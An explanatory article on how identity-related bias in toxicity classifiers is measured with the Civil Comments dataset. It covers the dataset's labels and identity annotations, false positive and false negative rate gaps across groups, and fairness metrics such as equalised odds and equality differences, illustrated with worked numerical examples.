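# Measuring bias across identity groups in toxicity classifiers with the Civil Comments dataset

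## Why do toxicity classifiers flag harmless comments that mention certain groups?

"I am a gay man" is a harmless sentence, but early toxicity classifiers scored it as toxic. A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates from a comment's text how likely people are to find it rude or abusive. News sites and social networks use these programs to decide which comments to publish, hide or pass to a human moderator. When the problem first became public, Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reported that a classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, rated "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic and gave "I am a man" a very low score.

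Jigsaw's researchers later assembled about 1.8 million comments from news sites, now known as the Civil Comments dataset, on which anyone could check for such errors. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset. For some 450,000 of the comments, human raters also noted every identity mention, meaning a reference to a group such as women or Muslims, whether or not the comment attacks that group. Researchers can therefore compare a classifier's mistakes from one group to the next.

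In this field, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a discussion. Raters judge this, and they often disagree.

### How a classifier turns a comment into a score

Toxicity classifiers are trained on comments labeled by human raters. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other, and asked at least ten crowd workers per comment whether it contained a personal attack. In a random sample, the majority saw an attack in only 0.9% of comments, which was too few to train a classifier. The team therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. The full set had 115,737 comments.

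The program receives each comment as a set of short sequences of words or characters. It adjusts a weight for each sequence until its outputs match the raters' judgments as closely as possible. It has no information about the author or the rest of the conversation. Later classifiers use neural networks that take more account of context, but they also give weight to anything in the text that helps predict the raters' judgments, including words that are not rude themselves.

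A toxicity classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the meaning of that score depends on the training labels. If seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, a developer can train the classifier towards 0.7, the share of raters who objected, or towards 1, because most of them did. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that the score then predicts the fraction of raters who would object in the first case, and the probability that most would object in the second. The score doesn't measure how vicious the comment is in either case.

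Scores are calibrated when they agree with observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the comments scored 0.8 are toxic. A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for comments that mention a particular group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a classifier on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and found an average discrepancy between score and frequency of 0.013 over the whole test set. The discrepancy was 0.096 among comments that mention gay or lesbian people and 0.144 among those that mention Jewish people. The last figure comes from only 83 comments sorted into 15 score bands, so chance accounts for part of it. The gap was smaller but still present for the groups with several hundred comments.

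To act on a score, a site picks a threshold and flags every comment above it. Jigsaw has published results from a classifier trained without precautions, which gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" 0.46. A threshold of 0.8 flags only the first sentence, 0.5 flags the first two, and 0.4 flags all three.

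Once there is a threshold, every comment falls under one of four outcomes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the counts for a classifier on 4,000 test comments from Civil Comments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 196 true positives | 120 false negatives |
| Non-toxic | 118 false positives | 3,566 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 118 out of 3,684, or 3.2%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it fails to flag, here 120 out of 316, or 38%. The classifier was therefore about twelve times as likely to misjudge a toxic comment as a harmless one, which does not support the claim in *Beyond Accuracy* that it leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards missing abuse. The paper bases that claim on the nearly equal counts of the two errors. Accuracy is not much help either, because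 the classifier was right on 94% of the comments and a program that flagged nothing would have been right on 92%.

This kind of table also pools all comments, so it doesn't show whether the 118 false positives are spread evenly across subjects or fall mostly on comments that mention a few groups. "Over-flagging" of a group means a high false positive rate among the comments that mention it.

### The word "gay" in the training data

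In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the high toxicity score of "I am a gay man" to the classifier's training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. They compiled a list of 51 identity terms by hand and counted how often the terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. Some of the counts follow, with ratios calculated by dividing one column by the other.

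| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

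In the team's held-out test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. A program that minimises its average error on such data does well to treat the word as evidence of toxicity, because that guess is right more often than not. To do better, it would have to use the rest of the sentence, but there were too few harmless sentences with the word for this to reduce the average error much. Borkan and colleagues note that, unless constrained, machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

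This can happen even when raters label every comment correctly. In its explanation for developers of the problem with Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, Google reports that an audit found the labels correct. The training set lacked harmless comments with identity terms. Google also says that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender were toxic, which is hard to reconcile with the Wikipedia counts. On the estimate above, the toxic share exceeds half only for "gay". It is close to half for "queer", but roughly 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black". Unless Perspective's training data differed considerably from the Wikipedia comments, the skew was severe for a few words and mild for most.

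Frequency does not explain every case. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere, yet Borkan and colleagues found that the first version of Perspective gave raised scores to harmless sentences containing it. One likely reason is that the word appeared in very few comments. The training set had about 12,000 toxic comments, so a word found in 0.01% of them appears in only one, which teaches a classifier almost nothing about the word. The classifier may then treat it much like words that appear in similar sentences, such as "homosexual".

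A comparison with swearing gives the frequency account some independent support. HateCheck, a suite of test sentences from 2021, contains slurs that group members use in solidarity and profanity used only for emphasis. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that all four classifiers in the original tests labelled most of the friendly slurs hateful but classified the harmless profanity almost perfectly. Their explanation is that harmless swearing is common in training data and friendly slurs are not.

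Comment length made the skew worse. Toxic comments tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that, among comments containing a given term, the proportion that were toxic varied with length. Their networks were also sensitive to length. "I am a gay man" is five words long, about the length of a typical insult, and the classifier has little to go on besides the word "gay".

### Adding harmless examples

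Dixon and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance by adding harmless text containing each of the most skewed terms. For each term, they added enough to match the proportion of toxic examples in the whole dataset, balancing each band of comment length separately. Asking raters to find enough harmless comments would have been expensive because such comments were rare, so the team took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were non-toxic. A check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5% of them. The team added 4,620 examples in total, less than 4% of the original training set.

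They then compared three versions of the classifier: the original, one trained with the 4,620 chosen passages, and a control trained with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times to allow for chance. They tested the versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". A classifier free of this bias would make errors at the same rate for every term.

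Adding the chosen passages reduced the total deviation of the terms' false positive rates from the overall rate by 29%. The deviation rose slightly in the control, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. The deviation in false negative rates also fell, by 16%. This matters because a classifier that had merely learned to treat any comment containing "gay" as harmless would have begun to miss insults. On ordinary talk-page comments, the classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before (0.959 against 0.960, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

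However, more than two thirds of the disparity in false positives remained. The method also requires knowing in advance which words to balance, and template sentences are far simpler than the comments people write on news articles.

Recent classifiers still rely on the same words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one experiment they replaced the name of a minority group with the name of a majority group and changed nothing else in the sentence. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the versions naming the majority group. The training data available to developers are also still unbalanced. In HateXplain, a public collection of social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for minorities were labeled as hate speech.

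Civil Comments has a milder form of the same skew. According to Borkan and colleagues, 28% of its comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, against 8% of all comments. A classifier trained on the dataset can therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, which is the bias the dataset was meant to expose. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for misleading cues of this sort in two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had been trained on Civil Comments. Six of the ten cues it found involved the names of religious, racial or other groups, and both models relied on all ten in every training run.

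### Who is mentioned and who is writing

A classifier can also treat people unequally because of how they write, even when they mention no group. Two studies from 2019 found this for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not confined to them.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of Twitter posts and ran them on tweets with vocabulary typical of Black or white users. One classifier labelled 17% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets. Those tweets had no toxicity labels, so the gap could reflect wrongful flags, a real difference in content, or both. Among tweets containing the same offensive keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

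In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier flagged 46% of the tweets in African American English that raters had judged inoffensive as offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The raters' judgments were part of the problem. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in. When asked how offensive tweets in African American English were to anyone, on a scale from 0 to 1, those raters gave an average of 0.44, compared with 0.55 from raters who weren't told the dialect.

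When raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, the labels are wrong, and adding more comments labeled by the same raters would not correct them. The error on "I am a gay man" had a different cause, an unbalanced sample with correct labels.

Civil Comments can measure only bias related to who is mentioned in a comment. Its raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and the dataset has no information on who wrote the comments. The results for Black people therefore include a white reader's remark about Black people but not a Black reader's complaint about local taxes. Dixon and colleagues had worked with the same limitation and gave the usual reason, which is that developers of comment classifiers rarely know anything about the commenters. A classifier could therefore have equal error rates for every identity in Civil Comments and still penalise the way some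 people write.

### What each error costs

A false positive can lead a site to remove a harmless comment about a group, often one written by a member of that group, since people mention their own identity when they talk about their lives. A false negative leaves abuse of the group online. Davidson and colleagues note that both errors can harm the people whom moderation is supposed to protect.

A lower threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless comments. Commercial services differ widely in how they make this tradeoff. Hartmann and colleagues tested them on a sample of Civil Comments that was half toxic and half harmless. Google's text moderation service flagged 58% of the harmless comments and missed 2% of the toxic ones, while Perspective flagged 3% and missed 21%.

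A classifier that depends on vocabulary can flag harmless comments about a group and also miss hostile comments about the same group. The services in that audit flagged neutral statements and replies to hate speech because they contained words like "gay" or "Muslim", and they missed hostile statements that avoided such words. Sabadin and colleagues argue that the two errors share this cause and that researchers should always measure them together. They concede that the claim is largely an inference, because most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different populations.

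The harm also depends on what a site does with the scores, so Dixon and colleagues distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the classifier, from "unfairness", an effect on people. If a classifier gives high scores to any comment containing "gay", and a site deletes everything above a threshold, its readers will find it hard to discuss the subject. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments about gay people will be published sooner than others. If the moderators release all the comments in one batch, the bias may not affect commenters at all.

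## What does the Civil Comments dataset record about each comment?

Civil Comments began as a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites worldwide used between 2015 and 2017. Readers who submitted a comment first had to rate randomly chosen comments by other people (Nario, Lees and colleagues, *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, 2021). When the plugin shut down at the end of 2017, its operators put the public comments in an open archive for researchers. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, the archive includes each comment's text, the time it was posted, the article and publication it appeared under, and the readers' civility ratings. It has no user IDs, so researchers cannot tell whether two comments have the same author.

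Jigsaw then had crowd workers label the comments for toxicity and some of the comments for the identities they mention. It released the results for a competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. The training data have 1,804,874 comments and the two test sets have 97,320 each, so some papers give the dataset's size as 1.8 million and others as 2 million.

### The first comment in the training data

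Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* reproduces the first training record in full. The comment in that record begins "This is so cool" and ends "Really great idea, well done!"

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `target` | Fraction of raters who found the comment toxic | 0 |
| `severe_toxicity`, `obscene`, `threat`, `insult`, `identity_attack`, `sexual_explicit` | Fraction who saw each subtype of toxicity | 0 for all six |
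| `toxicity_annotator_count` | Number of toxicity raters | 4 |
| 24 identity fields, such as `female` and `muslim` | Fraction of raters who saw a mention of each identity | empty |
| `identity_annotator_count` | Number of identity raters | 0 |
| `created_date` | Time of posting | 29 September 2015 |
| `article_id`, `publication_id` | Article and news site | 2006 and 2 |
| `parent_id` | The comment it replies to | empty |
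| `rating` | Status on the original platform | rejected |
| `funny`, `wow`, `sad`, `likes`, `disagree` | Reactions from readers | 0 for all five |

None of the four raters found this comment toxic, yet its status on the platform was "rejected". The status field therefore can't be used as a toxicity label, and studies of bias use the raters' answers instead.

### How raters judged toxicity

Jigsaw asked raters to label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and also asked them about subtypes of toxicity. The published `target` value is the fraction of raters who considered the comment toxic. A value of 0.5 means that half the raters did, but the other half may have chosen either "Not Toxic" or "Hard to Say".

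Most measures of bias need a yes-or-no label. The competition counted a comment as toxic if its `target` value was 0.5 or more, so a tie between raters makes a comment toxic. If a classifier flags a comment with a value of 0.4, that is a false positive, even though four in ten raters called the comment toxic.

Published descriptions differ on how many people rated each comment. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets that includes a version of Civil Comments, give a minimum of ten. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives ten as the standard number, with more than 100 for some comments. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) gives ten as the usual maximum, with more for some. Jigsaw's own figure, reported in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to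 spur development of AI*, is 3 to 10 raters per comment, with up to thousands for a few.

The rater counts in the dataset support Jigsaw's account. The comment in the table had four raters, so the minimum cannot be ten. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found a minimum of 3 raters per comment and a maximum of 4,936.

A label is more reliable when more people have rated the comment. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. It should count as non-toxic, but if four randomly chosen people rate it, there is a 35% chance that at least two will call it toxic, which would put it in the toxic class. With ten raters the chance is 15%, and with several hundred it is close to zero. Some of a classifier's apparent errors on borderline comments are therefore due to chance in who rated them. Researchers can check for this by repeating an analysis on comments with many raters, although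 that changes the sample, because Jigsaw did not assign extra raters at random.

### How raters marked identities

For the identity fields, raters answered questions such as "What races or ethnicities are referenced in the comment?" and picked from a list. The data have 24 options:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other gender |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual; homosexual, gay or lesbian; bisexual; other sexual orientation |
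| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other religion |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, white, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity |
| Disability | physical disability, intellectual or learning disability, psychiatric disability or mental illness, other disability |

Borkan and colleagues chose a range of identities that crowd workers could recognise and that were common enough to measure. Their list of these identities leaves out "Asian", but the released data and their results include it.

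Human raters labeled the identities mentioned in comments because a search for identity words misses many mentions. For example, "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people and "people who do not believe in any god" refers to atheists, but neither phrase contains the usual term for the group. The template sentences used by Dixon and colleagues had no such indirect mentions.

The identity values are also fractions, and researchers usually count a comment as mentioning a group if at least half of the raters said so. If only two of five raters noticed a reference to Muslims, the comment goes into the background, the pool of comments that researchers compare with the group. The background therefore contains some mentions of the group that most raters missed or did not accept.

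### Which comments have identity annotations

Identity raters checked only 448,000 comments, about 22% of the total. Papers usually round the number to 450,000. The identity fields of the other comments are empty, as in the first record, because nobody checked them for mentions of identity groups. Replacing the blanks with zeros adds about 1.4 million unchecked training comments to the background, including an unknown number that mention the group under study.

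Borkan and colleagues selected some of the 448,000 comments with models trained on earlier rounds of identity labeling, so the comments were not all chosen at random. They did this because news comments rarely mention most of these groups, and raters reading a random sample would have spent much of their time on comments that mentioned none of them.

Preselecting comments with a model trained to find identity mentions has two drawbacks. First, the share of annotated comments that mention a group such as Muslims is probably higher than the share on the news sites, so the dataset is a poor guide to how often people discussed each group. Second, the model probably finds obvious mentions more easily than indirect ones, which would tilt the sample towards comments that name a group outright. Classifiers that react to identity words may then look more biased than they would on a random sample of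 mentions. Nobody outside Jigsaw can easily correct for this, because the released records don't mark which comments were preselected.

The comments also come from a narrow setting. Koh and colleagues note that readers wrote most of them within a single year, and Nario and colleagues warn against applying findings from news comments to forums such as 4chan, where content and context can be very different.

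### How often comments about each group are toxic

Toxicity is much more common in comments that mention some identities than in the dataset as a whole. The figures below for gender and sexual orientation come from Borkan and colleagues. Those for religion and race are calculated from the group sizes that Koh and colleagues give for their test data, a subset of the same comments.

| Identity mentioned | Number of comments | Share toxic |
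|---|---|---|
| All comments, with or without a mention | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% |
| White | 7,969 | 28.2% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% |

The two sets of figures seem comparable, since the figures in Koh and colleagues' test data are 13.8% for comments that mention women and 15.4% for those that mention men.

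A high share of toxic comments does not necessarily mean that commenters attacked the group. Comments that mention white people are toxic about as often as comments that mention gay people, probably because white people come up in heated arguments about race, where a single comment often mentions Black people too. The same may be true of heterosexual people in arguments about gay rights.

These differences make simple comparisons between groups misleading. A program that flagged nothing would treat every comment alike, yet it would be correct on 92% of all comments and only 72% of those that mention gay people.

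Other common statistics also depend on the proportion of toxic comments in each group. A classifier might flag 3% of non-toxic comments and 60% of toxic ones, whatever group they mention. It would flag 7.6% of all comments but 19% of those that mention gay people, which looks like bias against them. Of the comments it flagged, 37% would be non-toxic overall but only 11% of those that mention gay people, which looks like bias in their favour. Both gaps arise only because a larger proportion of the comments that mention gay people are toxic. To find out whether a classifier treats a group differently, researchers have to compare its results across groups separately for toxic and non-toxic comments.

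### What the labels cannot show

The identity fields don't record whether the mentioned group is the target of the abuse. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) encountered this problem in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, where they used Civil Comments to test their statistical method for medical records. One of their examples is an angry comment about a boy who had killed a 200-year-old whale. The writer called the killing "mental sickness", so the comment is labeled as mentioning psychiatric disability or mental illness. It is also labeled toxic, but the insults are aimed at the boy.

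Shanmugam and Pierson responded by removing comments that mention more than one group in the same category, such as both men and women. This keeps a comment from counting towards both groups, but it doesn't show whom the comment targets. The whale comment, for example, mentions only one identity, so it would stay in the dataset.

The `identity_attack` field gives the fraction of raters who thought a comment attacked people for their identity, but it does not record which identity. If a comment mentions both Muslims and women and has a high value, a researcher still has to read it to learn who was attacked. This matters most when a classifier misses abuse, because a toxic comment that mentions women may be an attack on women or an insult to another reader in an argument about maternity leave.

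The raters also judged each comment without seeing the one it replied to. A reply such as "You would know" can be a compliment or an insult, depending on the previous comment. Jigsaw's *Research* page summarises a later study, based on the same comments, in which seeing the previous comment made some posts seem more toxic and others less so, and could change a significant subset of the labels. Giving classifiers the same context did not appear to improve them.

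Some groups are mentioned too rarely to measure reliably. The competition scored classifiers only on identities with more than 500 examples in the test data, according to the copy of its rules in Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*. The training data have 2,499 comments that mention transgender people. If such comments are equally common among the annotated test comments, there are about 260 of them, of which about 56 are toxic. An error rate based on 56 comments can easily be off by ten percentage points by chance. Groups that Jigsaw left off the list, such as immigrants or old people, have no label.

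### Later releases

Jigsaw and its collaborators have since added several sets of annotations, most of them to small parts of the dataset. One set contains the individual answers of almost 9,000 raters, so researchers can, for example, give more weight to raters who have proved reliable instead of relying on the published fractions. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) describes another set, for which new raters from three groups (LGBTQ people, African Americans and the general US population) rated 25,500 comments to test whether a rater's own identity affects the answer.

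The release on covert toxicity bears most directly on false positives. Nario and colleagues looked for veiled hostility, such as sarcasm, coded words and stereotypes, in about 50,000 comments that mentioned at least one identity. They chose comments that had low Perspective scores but that some raters had marked as identity attacks. Between 0 and 40% of the original raters had called each comment toxic, so all of them count as non-toxic under the usual rule. In the new round, 38% of the ratings were "covertly offensive" and another 11% were "overtly offensive".

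If a classifier flagged these comments, each would count as a false positive, though many readers would agree with the flag. Comments about a group that are labeled non-toxic are evidently not all harmless. The percentages do not apply to non-toxic comments in general, because Nario and colleagues chose cases on which the first raters had disagreed, and their instructions prompted the new raters to look for hidden meanings.

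The wording of such instructions can greatly affect ratings. In an early trial, 43% of raters failed to mark "Peter is an idiot" as overtly toxic. The figure fell to 5% after Nario and colleagues added two questions asking raters to think of toxic words and of communities that might take offence. The catalogue entry for the covert data also includes a June 2022 warning about a possible quality problem.

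Two smaller releases address other gaps. In one, raters marked the exact words that made each of about 10,600 comments toxic, which can show whether they objected to a slur or to something unrelated to the group. The other has new toxicity ratings for 9,969 comments, given by raters who could see the previous comment.

### Versions of the dataset

Researchers who say they used Civil Comments may have used different files. TensorFlow's default version has all 2 million comments but only the seven toxicity fields. A separate version adds the identity fields but contains only the 448,000 comments that have them. Neither includes the number of raters, so excluding comments with few ratings requires the original competition files, which Hugging Face describes. Some early work may also have used fewer identity labels, since VentureBeat reported that the first release had them for only about 250,000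 comments.

The WILDS version uses the same 448,000 comments, but it divides them differently between training and testing and merges several of the rarer identities.

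## How is over-flagging measured at a chosen threshold?

Once a site has picked a threshold, a researcher can calculate two error rates separately for the subgroup (the test comments that mention a given identity) and the background (the test comments that don't). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments flagged, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments missed.

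The FPR gap is the subgroup FPR minus the background FPR, and the FPR ratio is the subgroup FPR divided by the background FPR. A gap above 0, or a ratio above 1, means the classifier over-flags the subgroup compared with the background.

### An example with sixteen comments

Suppose a test set has sixteen comments, half of which mention some identity, and a classifier gives them these scores:

| | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
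|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Subgroup | 0.25, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.65, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 |

The subgroup's scores are higher in both columns. Its harmless comments average 0.50, against 0.16 for harmless background comments.

With a threshold of 0.5, the site catches all eight toxic comments. It also flags the harmless subgroup comments that scored 0.60 and 0.75, so the FPR is 50% for the subgroup and 0% for the background. With a threshold of 0.78, the site flags no harmless comments, so the FPR is 0% for both groups. But it misses two of the four toxic background comments and one of the four toxic subgroup comments.

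| Threshold | Background FPR | Subgroup FPR | Background FNR | Subgroup FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.62 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Every row uses the same classifier and comments, but a developer would report no over-flagging after testing only at a threshold of 0.78, and a gap of 75 percentage points after testing only at 0.35. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can drastically change these results.

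One remedy is to plot the FPR at every threshold. *How AI Fails* (2025) does this for posts in African American English and in standard American English, and concludes that the FPR is higher for posts in African American English whatever threshold a site sets. This can't be true at the ends of the scale, where a classifier flags everything or nothing, but a gap that persists across the middle of the range is better evidence than a gap at one threshold.

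Comparing two classifiers is harder, because a score of 0.5 may be common from one and rare from the other. Dixon and colleagues therefore gave each classifier its own threshold, where its FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary talk-page comments. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets its thresholds to match how common each label was in the training data. For the sixteen comments, both rules give a threshold between 0.60 and 0.65, where the FPR gap is 25 points.

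Such rules allow a fair comparison between classifiers, but a real site might never use the thresholds they produce. Suppose a classifier's FPR and FNR are both 10%, and 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments. Out of every 1,000 comments, it would flag 72 toxic ones and 92 non-toxic ones. Few sites would delete comments automatically if more than half of the deletions were mistakes.

### Gap or ratio

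The FPR ratio is undefined in four of the table's five rows because the background rate is zero. Ratios are also unstable when the rates are low. If a classifier flags 0.1% of harmless background comments and 0.4% of harmless subgroup comments, the ratio is 4, but the difference is only three comments in a thousand. Rates of 20% and 40% give a ratio of only 2, but a difference of 200 comments in a thousand. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) compared bias measures drawn from a survey of 146 papers and concluded in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* that ratios can mislead unless researchers also publish the underlying rates.

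### Equalised odds and the equality gap

The ideal behind these gaps comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if, among cases with the same true label, its decisions are statistically independent of the group. For comments, this means that two equations must hold:

P(flagged | toxic, subgroup) = P(flagged | toxic, background)

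P(flagged | non-toxic, subgroup) = P(flagged | non-toxic, background)

Equalised odds requires both the FNR and the FPR to be the same for the two groups. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to the cases that deserve the favourable outcome. In moderation the favourable outcome is publication, so equal opportunity requires only equal FPRs. The threshold of 0.78 satisfies equal opportunity in the example, but no threshold in the table satisfies equalised odds.

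The equality gap measures how far a classifier is from this ideal. Beutel and colleagues calculate it separately for each label:

Equality gap = |P(correct | label, subgroup) − P(correct | label, background)|

For non-toxic comments, the probability of a correct decision is 1 − FPR, so the equality gap is the size of the FPR gap. At a threshold of 0.5, the example has an equality gap of 50 points for non-toxic comments and 0 for toxic ones. At 0.78, the gap is 0 for non-toxic comments and 25 points for toxic ones.

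Some researchers reduce the pair to one number. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of toxicity classifiers built on language models, uses the larger of the two, which would be 50 points at the first threshold and 25 at the second. It doesn't show that the kind of error has changed. It also has no sign, so it doesn't show that at 0.78 the site misses more abuse in the background than in the subgroup. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend including at least one signed measure so that readers can see which group the errors fall on.

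The result also depends on the comparison group. For most of its results, *Your fairness may vary* puts all comments that mention a religion into one group and compares them with the rest. In Civil Comments, mentions of Christians are about twice as common as mentions of Muslims, so accurate results for comments about Christians could hide over-flagging of comments about Muslims. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, inserted the names of seven groups into identical sentences and compared each group with the average of the other six. One language model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about the other groups. This method measures differences between the seven groups precisely, but it can't detect an error that affects all of them equally.

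### Adding up many groups

To summarise bias across their 51 identity terms, Dixon and colleagues introduced two sums, known as equality differences:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

False negative equality difference = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|

FPR and FNR are the rates for the whole test set, FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates for comments containing the term t, and the sums run over all the terms. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds for every term, both sums are zero.

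The overall rate includes the term's own comments, which pulls it toward the term's own rate. In the example, the overall FPR at a threshold of 0.5 is 25%, so the subgroup adds 25 points to the sum, even though its FPR differs from the background's by 50 points. The effect is small when each term appears in only a small part of the test set.

A bigger problem is that the sums grow with the number of terms. If a classifier's FPR for every term differs from its overall FPR by 10 percentage points, its equality difference is 0.5 on a list of five terms and 5 on a list of fifty. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore divide by the number of groups, and they note that many studies have used only the original sums.

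Dixon and colleagues' own totals are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Adding harmless examples reduced their false positive equality difference by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. But each of the 51 terms can contribute at most 1, so the total for one classifier cannot exceed 51. The figures are probably sums over the ten copies the team trained of each classifier, in which case the average distance per term fell from nearly 15 percentage points to about 10.5.

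A sum also can't show which groups have the problem. One term that is 60 points off adds as much to it as six terms that are each 10 points off, so Czarnowska and colleagues urge researchers to publish the result for each group.

Researchers still use the equality differences. *C2PO* (Feng, An et al., 2025) adds the two into a single "bias" score for language models that answer questions involving social stereotypes. A Llama 2 model trained one way answered 50.4% of the questions in one test correctly and had a bias score of 5.6. Trained another way, it answered 86.8% correctly and had a slightly worse bias score, 5.8. Neither the equality differences nor their sum measures how high the error rates are. A program that flagged every comment would have an FPR of 100% for every group and a false positive equality difference of zero.

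### Why flag rates and accuracy mislead

Demographic parity, a different standard, requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments in each group, whatever the comments' labels. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to it.

One problem with parity is that it permits careless decisions about one of the groups. In the example, a program could flag the four toxic background comments and the four harmless subgroup comments. It would flag half of each group, which satisfies parity, but it would be wrong about every subgroup comment.

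The other is that a perfect classifier can fail parity. A classifier that made no mistakes on Civil Comments would flag 28.4% of the comments that mention homosexuality and 8.0% of all comments, a parity gap of about 20 points. To lower the first share to 8.0%, it would have to miss 72% of the toxic comments that mention homosexuality. To raise the overall share to 28.4%, it would have to flag 22% of all non-toxic comments.

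Comparing overall error rates has a similar weakness, because it mixes false positives with false negatives in proportions that depend on how often comments about each group are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, Surana found that a classifier's error rate was 19.9 points higher for comments that mention white people than for the background, and 16.5 points higher for those that mention gay or lesbian people. These gaps alone can't establish over-flagging, because comments about these groups are toxic so often that a program that flagged nothing would have gaps of about 20 points and no false positives.

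A classifier can also be equally accurate across groups and still over-flag some more than others. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports tests on Jigsaw's data in which one method of reducing bias cut the difference in accuracy across racial groups from 2.05 points to zero, while the difference in false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.50 to 3.90 points.

### When a single threshold is the right choice

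If a site applies a fixed threshold, only the errors at that threshold affect its commenters. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to commenting software for news organisations, describes one example. The software warned anyone whose comment had a Perspective score above a threshold, 0.8 by default, and let them revise the comment. If the new version still scored too high, the software withheld it until a moderator made a decision. The setup instructions, Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, give the same default.

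The FPR gap at 0.8 is the right measure for a site with this rule. Of the sixteen comments, the rule would stop one background comment and three subgroup comments, all toxic. The large gap at 0.5 would affect no one unless the site lowered its threshold.

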